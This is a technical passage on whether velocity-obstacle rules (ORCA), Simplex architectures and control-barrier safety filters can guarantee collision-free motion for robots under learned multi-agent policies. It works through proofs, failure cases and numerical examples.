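# Can velocity-obstacle collision avoidance guarantee safety beneath learned multi-agent policies?

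## The problem of many machines avoiding each other without a central controller

Multi-agent collision avoidance is the problem of moving several robots through a shared space, each towards its own goal, without any of them touching. A single computer that knew every robot's position could plan all the movements together. *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (Dergachev and Yakovlev, 2025) notes that such a computer is often unavailable, so each robot has to choose its own commands from what it can sense. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a team decentralised if its robots decide from their own sensor data alone, and distributed if they also exchange messages, though it notes that the field uses the two words interchangeably. A team that needs no messages can grow large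 and keeps working where radio links are poor. However, according to *Forecast-Driven MPC for Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), it is harder to guarantee such a team's safety and to keep its robots from blocking each other in tight spaces.

### Robots crossing a room

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulate an example of this problem in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. Disc-shaped robots with a radius of 15 cm start evenly spaced on a circle, 4 m from the centre of a 10 m by 10 m arena. Each robot's goal is directly across the circle from its start, so all the straight routes meet in the middle, where there are also round obstacles. Each robot has its own sensors and controller.

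The *state* of this system is the position of every robot and obstacle, plus the robots' velocities where they matter. An *action* is the command a controller sends to its robot's motors. The *control period* is the time between commands, here 0.05 seconds. At 2 m/s a robot covers 10 cm in that time, so the gap between two robots approaching head-on shrinks by 20 cm before either can react.

Two motion models are standard, and they differ in how quickly a robot can change its velocity. In the *single integrator*, the action u is a velocity, and the robot's position p changes by p(t+1) = p(t) + Δt·u(t), where Δt is the control period. The robot can go from full speed to a stop between one command and the next. In the *double integrator*, the action u is an acceleration, and the velocity v and position change by v(t+1) = v(t) + Δt·u(t) and p(t+1) = p(t) + Δt·v(t+1). Acceleration is limited,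 to 6 m/s² in the crossing test, so the robot needs distance to stop. A robot with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres, which at 2 m/s is about 33 cm, slightly more than the robot's width.

The double integrator is closer to real machines, which cannot lose most of their speed instantly, and it changes what a controller can guarantee. A single-integrator robot that has kept its distance can always stand still, but Gadipudi and colleagues note that a double-integrator robot coasting towards an obstacle may reach a state in which no permitted acceleration meets the safety condition. *Feasibility* means that at least one acceptable action exists, and a robot can easily lose it before any collision happens.

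### Learned policies and what each robot can see

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a robot has observed into an action. Engineers can write one by hand, but in *multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (MADRL), several agents learn theirs as neural networks, by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a simulator. Training scores the outcomes and adjusts the networks towards actions that scored well. In the crossing test, a robot gains at least 300 points for reaching its goal and loses 30 for hitting another robot. (In the authors' own training runs, a filter blocks every collision, so the penalty is never applied.) Such scoring discourages collisions but doesn't forbid them. Dergachev and Yakovlev observe that policies learned this way can be quick and adaptable, but often lack theoretical guarantees and need training for the particular scenario.

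Each robot in the crossing test senses only what lies within 2.5 or 3 m of it, depending on the motion model. Real sensors add noise, and their readings are slightly out of date by the time the motors respond. Sensors also cannot measure what a neighbour is about to do. This condition, in which an agent acts on incomplete, noisy or late information about the true state, is called *partial observability*.

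Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a team whose members share one reward. At each step, every agent acts on its own observations, the state changes with a probability that depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent receives a new observation that reveals only part of the result. Because a single observation can be misleading, a good policy generally has to use an agent's whole history of observations.

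That makes the search for a good policy enormous. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations over five steps, then by Amato's rough count each agent has 2³² possible policies, and the pair has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. If both could see the true state, and there were ten possible states, the pair would have about a million policies. No practical method checks every policy, but the comparison explains why a learner that does well when it sees the whole scene may struggle when it sees only part of it.

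The usual response is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, an extra network, the critic, uses the full state of the simulator to evaluate the team's joint action. The actor, the network that picks a robot's actions, receives only what that robot would sense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative learning and adds that the critic plays no part at execution. The deployed robot therefore has no access to the hidden part of the scene. It relies on what the actor learned from the critic's evaluations, which may or may not include slowing down where unseen traffic is likely.

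### Safety filters

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It passes on proposed actions that meet a safety condition and replaces those that don't. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a filter into a monitor, which checks the proposed action, a fallback policy, which can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme, which determines what the robot does when the check fails. Some filters leave the policy alone until the last safe moment and then switch to the fallback, which can make the motion jerky if the policy keeps driving the robot towards the safety limit. Others solve a small optimisation problem in every control period to find the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which usually gives a smoother correction.

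A robot is safe here only if it can also avoid future collisions. A *safe set* is a set of collision-free states such that, from any state in the set, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. A double-integrator robot 10 cm from a wall and heading straight for it at 2 m/s has not collided, but it needs 33 cm to stop, so it is outside every safe set. If the robot starts in a safe set and the filter allows only actions that keep it there, the robot stays safe whatever the learned policy proposes. A non-learned filter with this property is a *safety floor*.

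*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists conditions that the guarantee depends on: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, a filter that finishes computing in time, a feasible corrective action, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A team adds a further difficulty because its robots must also avoid each other. Keeping clear of a wall is a property of one robot, but Garg and colleagues class keeping clear of each other as a property of the joint state, which no robot in a decentralised team fully observes or controls.

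They also distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from *liveness*, which means that something good eventually does. If all the robots stop permanently, the system is safe but not live, because the robots never reach their destinations.

### What a robot can promise when others move

No controller can guarantee that nothing will ever hit its robot, since another machine may drive into the robot while it stands in a corner. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses graded definitions of safety, which differ in the collisions they count against the robot. *Static safety* means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. *Passive safety* means that it is at rest if a collision occurs. A passively safe robot may still stop right in front of a machine that can no longer brake in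 time. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave other machines enough room to stop.

Each step up requires more space. For passive safety, the gap to a moving obstacle has to cover the robot's braking distance, the distance it travels before its next decision, and the distance the obstacle could travel towards it in that time. The table applies the formulas of Mitsch and colleagues to a robot from the crossing test that moves at a steady 2 m/s, decides every 0.05 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The other robots have the same top speed and brakes and react within 0.05 s.

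| Guarantee | What the robot must know about others | Gap it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 0.43 m |
| Passive safety | Their top speed | 1.20 m |
| Passive friendly safety | Their top speed, weakest braking and slowest reaction | 1.63 m |

A dozen robots in an arena 10 m wide cannot all keep 1.63 m clear on every side while crossing the middle at full speed, so they have to slow down or wait. If everything moving in the arena is passively safe, no collisions happen, because any two that collided would both have to be at rest at the moment of contact. The stronger definition matters when some of the others are careless but will still brake once they notice the robot.

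### A theorem, a probability bound and a measured rate

Researchers support claims of safety with three quite different kinds of evidence, and the work of Gadipudi and colleagues contains all three.

Their theorem concerns single-integrator robots that have learned from a filter and now run without it. It proves that no two robots ever collide if they start with the required margins and their policy never closes the gap between any two of them more than 0.6 m/s faster than the filter's rule would allow (the figure follows from the paper's settings). It does not establish whether a given trained network stays within that limit. The theorem also concerns a mathematical model of the robots, and Mitsch and colleagues stress that a proof about a model cannot show that the model is realistic. For double integrators, the corresponding theorem has an extra error term that can use up most of the safety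 margin at this control period, so the paper relies on measurement instead.

A probability bound allows the condition to fail sometimes and limits how often that leads to a collision. The bound in the same paper is derived from the error that remains after training, and it assumes that the deployed robots do not meet any type of situation much more often than training sampled it. It applies to one pair of robots, or one robot and one obstacle, at one time step, and the paper multiplies it by the number of steps to cover a longer run. An episode in the crossing test can last 1,000 steps, over which a bound of one in a thousand per step adds up to 100% and so puts no useful limit on the risk. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) instead multiplies the chances of staying safe at each step. This helps only a little, because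 a 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps guarantees just a 37% chance for the whole run. The true risk may be far lower than either bound.

The third kind of evidence is a count of collisions in simulation. With local sensing and no filter, the trained policies had none in 1,800 test episodes. *Physical AI* gives a rule of thumb: after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,800 episodes, that limit is about one collision in 600. But the episodes are split across two motion models and three layouts, with 300 for each combination, so the limit for any single combination rises to about 1%. Exact confidence intervals of this type also require independent episodes drawn from one fixed distribution, as *CORE-RL* (2026) states, and here each set of 300 comes from only three training runs.

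A count of collision-free episodes is even weaker evidence of safety under new conditions. When double-integrator policies trained with three robots were tested in a crossing with sixteen, 7% of the episodes had a collision. This does not contradict the 1,800 collision-free episodes, because the test was different.

In their survey, Garg and colleagues distinguish guarantees that hold in theory from guarantees whose assumptions also hold in practice. They credit filters with both, reinforcement learning with built-in safety constraints with only the first, and ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning with neither. The rating for filters is broad because the category covers methods with very different assumptions, and engineers still have to check those assumptions for their own robot.

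### The question and three answers to it

One family of hand-written rules uses the *velocity obstacle*, the set of velocities that, if held, would make a robot collide with a given neighbour within a fixed time. Under suitable assumptions, a robot that always picks a velocity outside these sets provably avoids its neighbours. Policies learned through multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (MADRL) may move robots more skilfully, but usually the only evidence of their safety is a measured collision rate. Can the geometric rule guarantee safety when a learned policy guides the robots, and where does that guarantee fail, especially when robots see only part of the scene?

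One approach uses a fixed velocity-obstacle rule to correct the learned policy's proposed velocity where necessary. Another, taken by Gadipudi and colleagues, uses a filter to teach the policy during training, then deploys the policy without it. A third keeps a filter after deployment but replaces velocity obstacles with another method, such as control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe set, or a braking manoeuvre that always stays available.

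## How velocity obstacles rule out a collision, and on what assumptions

A velocity obstacle turns the question of where two robots will be over the next few seconds into one about their current velocities. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) use velocity obstacles in *NavRL++* to correct the output of a learned navigation policy, and they credit velocity obstacles to a 1998 paper by Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller. In the classical form, one robot does all the avoiding. A later form, *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), splits the work between the two robots without communication, so it is the natural candidate for a decentralised team.

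### The velocities that lead to a collision

Take two disc-shaped robots, A and B. Let p be the position of B's centre relative to A's, and let R be the sum of the two radii, so that the discs overlap when their centres are less than R apart. Let v be A's velocity minus B's, which is how A appears to move if B is treated as standing still. If both robots hold their velocities for t seconds, A moves by tv relative to B, and the distance between the centres becomes |tv − p|. With a *time horizon* of T seconds, the velocity obstacle is the set

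VO = { v : |tv − p| < R for some t between 0 and T }.

For a single moment t, dividing the inequality by t gives |v − p/t| < R/t, which describes a disc in the plane of velocities with centre p/t and radius R/t. A relative velocity inside this disc makes the robots overlap t seconds from now. The velocity obstacle is the union of these discs for every moment up to T. The disc for t = T is the smallest and the closest to the origin. Earlier moments give larger discs further out, because a robot has to move faster to collide sooner.

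The radius of each disc and the distance to its centre are both proportional to 1/t, so a line from the origin that is tangent to one disc is tangent to all of them. This line makes an angle α with p, where sin α = (R/t)/(|p|/t) = R/|p|. Together, the discs fill a cone of half-angle arcsin(R/|p|) with a rounded end instead of a tip. The rounded end is part of the edge of the disc for t = T.

The straight sides of the cone are its *legs*. A relative velocity just outside a leg takes A past B on that side. A relative velocity that falls short of the front points at B but is too slow to reach it within T seconds.

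Suppose robots A and B each have a radius of 0.5 m and approach head-on at 1 m/s, with A's centre at the origin, B's 4 m away at (4, 0), and T = 5 s. Then R = 1 m, p = (4, 0) and v = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). The cone's half-angle is arcsin(1/4), or 14.5 degrees. The disc for t = T has its centre at (0.8, 0) and a radius of 0.2, so the obstacle's front crosses the axis at 0.6 m/s. The relative velocity of 2 m/s is well inside the obstacle, which is correct because the 3 m gap between the robots will close in 1.5 seconds, less than T.

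The time horizon determines how early the robots react. With T = 1 s, the front would cross the axis at 3 m/s, and the robots would not react until the gap had shrunk to 2 m. With no limit on T, the front shrinks to the origin and the obstacle becomes a full cone. Air traffic research uses this case. The NASA report *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications* (Narkawicz and Muñoz, 2011) defines two aircraft as in conflict if their current velocities would bring them within a set distance, typically 5 nautical miles, at any future time. A long horizon gives early, gentle corrections, but it forbids slow movement towards robots that are still far away.

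### Half of the change for each robot

If B is certain to keep its velocity, A can avoid the collision alone by moving the relative velocity out of the obstacle. But if B runs the same program, each robot in the example would swerve by the full amount, so together they would swerve twice as much as needed. At the next decision, each robot's original course would be clear again, given the other's new velocity, so both would swing back. The conflict would return, and the robots would weave from side to side as they approached.

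The reciprocal rule avoids this by giving each robot half of the change. Let u be the smallest change in velocity that takes v to the boundary of the velocity obstacle. If A adds u/2 to its velocity and B subtracts u/2 from its own, the relative velocity changes by exactly u.

The rule leaves each robot some freedom, because it sets a minimum change in one direction only. Let n be the arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the obstacle at v + u, and write v_A and v_B for the current velocities. A may choose any new velocity a for which

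(a − v_A − u/2) · n ≥ 0,

and B may choose any new velocity b for which

(b − v_B + u/2) · n ≤ 0.

Each condition permits a half-plane, meaning everything on one side of a straight line. If v is inside the obstacle, u and n point the same way and at least one robot has to change course. If v is outside, u points back towards the obstacle, and the condition lets each robot use up no more than half of the remaining margin. Without this second case, two robots on safe courses could turn towards each other at the same moment. The sign is easy to get wrong in code. For example, the constraint that Xu and colleagues print uses u as the outward direction, which is correct only when v is inside the obstacle.

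The robots must arrive at the same u independently, so the rule starts from their current velocities, which each can observe, rather than their preferred ones. Each robot collects one half-plane per neighbour, adds its speed limit, and only then uses its own preference, picking the permitted velocity nearest to the one it prefers. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles*, describe this as a low-dimensional linear program, which computers solve quickly. In their tests with up to 30 moving obstacles, ORCA averaged between 2.4 and 3.4 milliseconds per decision.

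With a learned policy on top, the policy proposes the preferred velocity and the rule acts as a safety filter. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of correction, with one half-space per obstacle, and choose the nearest permitted velocity. However, their robot starts from the policy's proposed velocity and makes the whole change itself.

In the head-on example, the nearest boundary point lies on a leg, because v is 2 × sin 14.5°, or 0.5 m/s, from either leg and 1.4 m/s from the front. Choosing the upper leg gives a nearest point of (1.875, 0.484), so u = (−0.125, 0.484) m/s. A changes its velocity from (1, 0) to (0.94, 0.24), and B changes from (−1, 0) to (−0.94, −0.24). Each robot turns 14.5 degrees to its own left and slows down by about 3%. Two seconds later they pass with their centres exactly 1 m apart, so the discs touch without overlapping. Since the rule puts the new relative velocity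 on the edge of the velocity obstacle, a robot that needs a visible gap has to calculate with radii larger than the real ones.

If the robots approached more slowly, at 0.35 m/s each, the relative velocity would be (0.7, 0) and the front would be the nearest part of the boundary. Then u = (−0.1, 0), and both robots would slow to 0.30 m/s without turning. At that speed, the gap would take exactly 5 seconds to close. If they repeated the calculation as they approached and still preferred to go straight ahead, they would keep slowing down and never touch, but they would also never get past each other.

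### Why the rule works for a pair

The proof has to show that any velocity A may choose and any velocity B may choose are safe in combination. It starts from the shape of the obstacle. The disc for an earlier moment t is the disc for T enlarged by the factor T/t, so every velocity in the obstacle has the form s·w, where w lies in the disc for T and s is at least 1. Take two such velocities, s₁w₁ and s₂w₂, and any point on the straight line between them:

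λs₁w₁ + (1 − λ)s₂w₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

This equals S times a weighted average of w₁ and w₂, where S = λs₁ + (1 − λ)s₂. The average lies in the disc for T because a disc contains the line segment between any two of its points. S is at least 1, so the point is also in the velocity obstacle. The obstacle therefore contains the segment between any two of its points, which makes it *convex*. A convex set lies entirely on one side of the tangent at any point of its boundary, so a relative velocity w is outside the obstacle whenever (w − v − u) · n ≥ 0.

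Now subtract B's condition from A's. The two halves of u add up to a whole, and v_A − v_B is v, which leaves

((a − b) − v − u) · n ≥ 0.

This is the condition just derived, with the new relative velocity a − b in place of w. So a − b is outside the velocity obstacle, which by definition means that |t(a − b) − p| ≥ R at every time t from 0 to T, and the robots do not collide for at least T seconds.

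The argument depends on each robot's final velocity lying in its half-plane, not on the robot's preferred velocity. It also extends to any number of robots, because it applies to each pair separately. The only extra requirement is that every robot can find one velocity that satisfies all its half-planes at once.

T seconds of safety become lasting safety if the robots repeat the calculation before the time runs out. Two robots with the same top speed can always find a permitted velocity, because the average of their current velocities is always permitted. If both adopted it, they would stop moving relative to each other, so robots that start separated could not collide. Geometrically, the origin is never on the inner side of a tangent to the front or the legs, so the average satisfies both conditions. With three or more robots, each pair has a different average, and this argument no longer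 guarantees that a permitted velocity exists.

Narkawicz and Muñoz prove a more general result for aircraft, with no time horizon. They checked every theorem in PVS, a program that mechanically verifies each step of a proof. The two aircraft may split the change in any proportion, and one may even make all of it. An equal split gives the same half-planes as the reciprocal rule on a leg. The aircraft are also safe if both make the full change, provided they pass on the same side, although they turn further than necessary.

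The same work shows that a similar rule can fail. One algorithm that Narkawicz and Muñoz examine can divide between two aircraft the angle through which their relative velocity has to turn, instead of the change in velocity. In their example, one aircraft flies at 500 knots, 5.8 nautical miles behind another flying at 250 knots in the same direction. If each manoeuvres for half of the angle, they pass less than 4.1 nautical miles apart, short of the required 5.

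A second algorithm, the Modified Voltage Potential method from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, finds the predicted point of closest approach and moves it outwards to the edge of the 5-mile circle. The path to that new point is not a tangent, so it usually cuts across the circle. When both aircraft use the method, their combined manoeuvres often produce enough separation, but Narkawicz and Muñoz give a case in which the aircraft still pass less than 4.85 miles apart. Both algorithms move the aircraft away from each other, but neither guarantees the required distance.

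### What the proof assumes

The table lists each assumption behind the guarantee and what happens in the head-on example if that assumption alone fails. Each distance is how close the centres would come if the discs could move through each other, so anything below 1 m is a collision.

| Assumption | How it fails in the example | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots know the exact positions, velocities and radii | B is really 10 cm further towards the side A turns to | 0.90 m |
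| The neighbour applies the same rule, with the same horizon | B keeps its old velocity | 0.50 m |
| Both choose the same leg | A takes the upper leg and B the lower | 0 m |
| Robots reach their new velocities at once | Each can accelerate at only 0.5 m/s² | 0.88 m |
| Robots hold those velocities until they next check | Both return to their old velocities after 1 s without checking | 0.48 m |
| Every robot has a permitted velocity | Cannot fail with two equally fast robots | – |

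The last assumption can fail with only three robots. With the same radii, distances and horizon as before, suppose a robot stands still while two others close in from opposite sides at 0.7 m/s each. One half-plane requires it to move right at 0.05 m/s or more, and the other requires it to move left at 0.05 m/s or more, so no velocity satisfies both. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* that constraints based on control barrier functions can conflict in the same way. Xu and colleagues' robot stops when it finds no permitted velocity, which gives passive safety at best.

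The worst result in the table occurs when the robots disagree about which way to pass. A turns to its left and B to its right, so both drift in the same direction at the same rate and meet head-on after 1.6 seconds. In most encounters the geometry prevents this, because the relative velocity is closer to one leg of the velocity obstacle than to the other, and both robots find the same leg since they see the same scene from opposite ends. In a perfectly symmetric approach the legs are equally close, so the robots need a convention for choosing a side.

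*The Search for Effective Algorithms for Recovery from Loss of Separation*, by Butler, Hagen and colleagues, gives a suitable rule for choosing a side in encounters between aircraft. If p = (p₁, p₂) and v = (v₁, v₂) are one aircraft's position and velocity relative to the other, the rule in effect chooses the side from the sign of p₁v₂ − p₂v₁. The other aircraft uses −p and −v, but the minus signs cancel, so it gets the same sign. In a head-on approach the value is zero, but Narkawicz and Muñoz define the sign of zero as positive, so the aircraft still agree.

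This convention works only if both aircraft calculate with the same data. Butler and colleagues show a case where the heading of one aircraft wavers between 229 and 230 degrees, as sensor noise might cause it to do. At 229 degrees the recommended manoeuvre is a left turn to 183 degrees, and at 230 it is a right turn to 291. Two robots whose measurements differ by one degree could therefore choose opposite sides. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle state in *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers* that their algorithm guarantees agreement without communication if computations and information are perfectly reliable.

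Aviation engineers have not always been willing to rely on aircraft coordinating without communication. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), compatible vertical manoeuvres are easy to define, but it is less clear which horizontal manoeuvres are compatible. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, therefore uses messages to coordinate horizontal manoeuvres. One aircraft acts as leader, looks up its own manoeuvre, and then looks up the message to send in a separate table. The other aircraft then chooses a compatible manoeuvre. This solves the problem of agreement but requires a radio link, which the reciprocal rule was meant to avoid.

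The proof also assumes that robots change velocity instantaneously, which holds for the single integrator but not the double integrator. Each robot in the example has to change its velocity by 0.25 m/s. With acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², this takes half a second, during which the robots have on average made only half of the required change. They lose 0.25 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.125 m of clearance, so their centres pass 0.875 m apart. At the 6 m/s² of the crossing test, the same change takes about 0.04 seconds and reduces the clearance by only 1 cm.

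One remedy is to calculate with a larger combined radius. At 0.5 m/s², a radius of 1.17 m instead of 1 m would be just enough here. But for a given turn the loss grows with the square of the approach speed, so a margin that suits this encounter would be too small for a faster one.

Another remedy is to keep recalculating, since a robot that has fallen behind can turn harder at the next decision if there is time left. Butler and colleagues found that imperfect data and delayed manoeuvres did not change the recommended solution while aircraft were well apart, because there was often time to correct the first errors. Once the aircraft were closer than the required separation, the same assumptions were no longer good enough. In one simulated encounter, the final headings were safe, but the turns towards them brought the aircraft within 0.01 nautical miles (about 19 m) of each other.

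Gao and colleagues tested ORCA on a simulated robot with limited acceleration in an arena 25 m square. The moving obstacles avoided each other but ignored the robot. In 100 trials at each density, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 97% of trials with 10 obstacles, 86% with 20 and 67% with 30. These trials broke several assumptions at once, because the obstacles did not do their half of the avoiding or keep their velocities constant.

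In the same tests, *acceleration-velocity obstacles*, a variant that accounts for how gradually a robot reaches its target velocity, succeeded in 98%, 98% and 85% of the trials. The difference at the two higher densities suggests that the acceleration limit, by delaying velocity changes, caused a large share of ORCA's failures, though the methods differ in other ways too. The variant's remaining failures at the highest density show that accounting for the delay is not enough when the obstacles do not cooperate.

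The results were better when every robot followed the rule. Gao and colleagues also placed 4, 8 or 12 robots on a circle with a radius of 10 m and sent each to the opposite side. When all of them ran ORCA, no two robots collided, even though their acceleration was still limited. The crossing took 12.4 seconds with 4 robots and 22.1 seconds with 12. This small, perfectly symmetric test gives little evidence about the true collision rate, but the result is consistent with the proof because the robots shared the work of avoiding each other, as the rule requires, and had room to correct the errors caused by changing velocity gradually.

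Gao and colleagues use accelerations instead of velocities. They define the set of constant accelerations that would lead to a collision and derive one half-plane of safe accelerations for each obstacle. Their method succeeded in 99%, 98% and 96% of the trials with obstacles that ignored the robot. The robot no longer has to change velocity instantly, but the proof still assumes that the obstacle's acceleration is known and stays constant between decisions. If the half-planes conflict with each other or with the robot's acceleration limit, the controller relaxes them and the guarantee no longer holds.

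## The case for keeping a geometric layer under the learned policy

The case for keeping a geometric layer rests on the proof of reciprocal avoidance, which covers the velocity a robot executes, not the one it prefers. If every command must pass a fixed check before it reaches the motors, the safety proof doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without a new proof.

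Engineers often change the learned policy. For NavRL++, the 2026 successor to their 2024 navigation system NavRL, Xu and colleagues replaced a convolutional network with a transformer, changed the training and fine-tuned the result under simulated noise and delays. The success rate in their densest test with moving obstacles rose from 38% to 84%, which is a large improvement but still far from a guarantee. The old network's results are no evidence about the new one, but a proof about the geometric layer would apply equally to both.

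Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove that a faster one does. They let the fast program rearrange a list through a verified interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. Then they check in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does, and would do so even if a person sorting by hand took the fast program's place.

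A robot's command is harder to check, because there is usually no single correct answer. Sha's system therefore rejects a command if it might take the robot to a state from which a simple, trusted controller could no longer stabilise it. Otherwise, the system accepts the command without proof that it is correct.

### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which combines an unverified advanced controller, a baseline controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that selects which one drives the machine. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories and defence systems to install new control software without shutting down. In one demonstration, audience members could put arbitrary bugs into the software that balanced an inverted pendulum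 without degrading the control. The decision module checks the state of the physical machine and ignores the internal state of the controller, so the same argument applies if the new software is a neural network.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) let a conventional path-following controller, the baseline, override a learned one. Their delivery robot drives along a pavement about 2 m wide and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. In each control period, the decision module predicts where the learned command would take the robot. The robot executes the command if the baseline could still keep it within the limit from the predicted state. Otherwise, the baseline takes over for at least a minimum *dwell time*, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable. A badly trained policy would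 make the robot slower or clumsier, but it would not weaken the guarantee that the robot stays within 1 m of its path.

The layer still needs verification. Sha lists three requirements: faults in the advanced software must not corrupt the baseline or the decision module, the baseline must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address the first two by running the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition. If it crashes, produces its output late or is compromised by a cyberattack, the other virtual machine can still stop the vehicle.

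Separate software does not help if both controllers rely on the same faulty perception, so *Perception Simplex* and its successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), extend the architecture to the perception software. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still propose Simplex as the runtime safety layer for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models.

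### A decision module on every robot

The original architecture has one controller and one machine. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) adapt it for a team without a central computer in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, giving every robot its own advanced controller, baseline and decision module. Each robot uses only its own state and those of its neighbours, and some robots can be under baseline control while others are not. Their design uses control barrier functions instead of velocity obstacles, but it divides the work between two robots in much the same way as the reciprocal rule.

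It starts by defining which states are *recoverable*. Take two robots whose centres are d apart and approaching at a closing speed s. Each can brake at up to a_max, so together they can reduce the closing speed at 2a_max, and they need s²/(4a_max) metres to do so. The pair is recoverable if this leaves them at least a minimum distance D apart. An equivalent condition is that

h = √(4a_max(d − D)) − s

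is not negative. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair could still stop in time, so h is the speed they have to spare. The whole team counts as recoverable if every pair of neighbours is.

The decision module then determines whether the robot could lose this property before the next check. It calculates how fast h would fall if both robots accelerated in the worst possible way, multiplies that rate by the control period, and switches to the baseline if h is smaller than the result. The test covers every command the robot could physically carry out, so it does not use the advanced controller's actual command or depend on how the policy behaves.

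In the flocking test of Mehmood and colleagues, a_max is 5 m/s², D is 2 m and the control period is 0.1 seconds. Suppose two of these robots approach head-on at 2 m/s each. When they are 3.5 m apart, they could stop in time from a closing speed of up to 5.48 m/s. They are closing at 4 m/s, so h is 1.48 m/s. In the worst case h could fall by about 1.73 m/s in one period, which would make it negative, so both robots switch to their baselines. They need 0.8 m to stop and have 1.5 m before they are D apart, so they switch well before they have to brake.

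The baseline has one job, which is to increase the spare speed as fast as it can, with most weight on the neighbour that is closest to the limit. It also has to obey a hard constraint for each neighbour. The barrier function limits how fast h may fall, and this limit takes the form

P·a₁ + Q·a₂ ≤ b,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two robots' accelerations, and P, Q and b depend on their current positions and velocities. Neither robot can enforce this alone, because neither knows what the other is about to do. The architecture therefore splits the constraint in two:

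P·a₁ ≤ b/2 and Q·a₂ ≤ b/2.

If each robot obeys its own half, the two inequalities add up to the original constraint. In a head-on approach at the highest safe closing speed, b is −2a_max, so each robot has to brake at its maximum, a_max. The split also rules out some safe combinations, such as one robot braking gently while the other brakes harder than its half requires.

The decision module returns control to the advanced controller only when h is large enough to cover several periods of worst-case behaviour. This prevents the robot from switching rapidly back and forth between its two controllers.

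Under the theorem, no two robots ever come closer than D if the team starts in a recoverable state and every robot runs the architecture. The proof is by induction over control periods. If either robot in a pair is still under its advanced controller, that robot's test has just established that no action by either of them can make the pair unrecoverable within the period. If both are under baseline control, the two half-constraints keep the pair recoverable. Every pair is therefore recoverable at the next check.

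The theorem assumes that each robot accurately senses the positions and velocities of all neighbours within range and, for simplicity, that all robots run their checks at the same moment. It also implicitly assumes that the baseline can always find an acceleration that obeys every half-constraint. Mehmood and colleagues do not prove this, and it can fail when two robots close in on a third, as it did for the reciprocal rule. If both pairs are already closing as fast as the constraint allows, the robot in the middle has to accelerate at a_max in both directions at once.

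The switching test also has a small gap. It uses the rate at which h can fall at the start of the period, but that rate grows as the robots get closer. In the head-on example at 3.65 m, h is 1.74 m/s and the threshold is 1.70 m/s, so the advanced controllers keep control. If both robots then accelerate towards each other for 0.1 seconds, they end up 3.20 m apart and closing at 5 m/s. They need 1.25 m to stop but have only 1.20 m before they reach the minimum distance, so they will break it by 5 cm. Using the fastest rate at which h can fall at any point in the period would close the gap. A supporter of fixed layers would prefer this kind of error because anyone can find and fix it with arithmetic, without examining the neural network.

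In simulation, Mehmood and colleagues had 15 robots form a flock under simple steering rules. The architecture kept the robots from coming closer than D, which they did repeatedly without it, and the flock settled at about 18 seconds instead of about 40. The baselines had control 2.5% of the time on average. In a second test, four robots headed for their waypoints on collision courses under advanced controllers that ignored the other robots, and the architecture kept them apart. Both tests were single runs with hand-written controllers. The proof also applies to learned controllers, but the low rate of intervention may not, because a policy that often drives towards its neighbours would spend much more time under baseline control.

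### Correcting a learned command with velocity obstacles

A velocity-obstacle layer adjusts the command instead of switching controllers, so the policy keeps as much influence as safety allows.

The two discs from the earlier example, 4 m apart and approaching head-on at 1 m/s each, show how this works. With the upper leg chosen, the outward direction is n = (−0.25, 0.97), and A's half-plane turns out to pass through the origin. A may therefore choose any velocity a for which

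−0.25·a_x + 0.97·a_y ≥ 0,

which means that it has to head at least 14.5 degrees to its left if it keeps moving forward.

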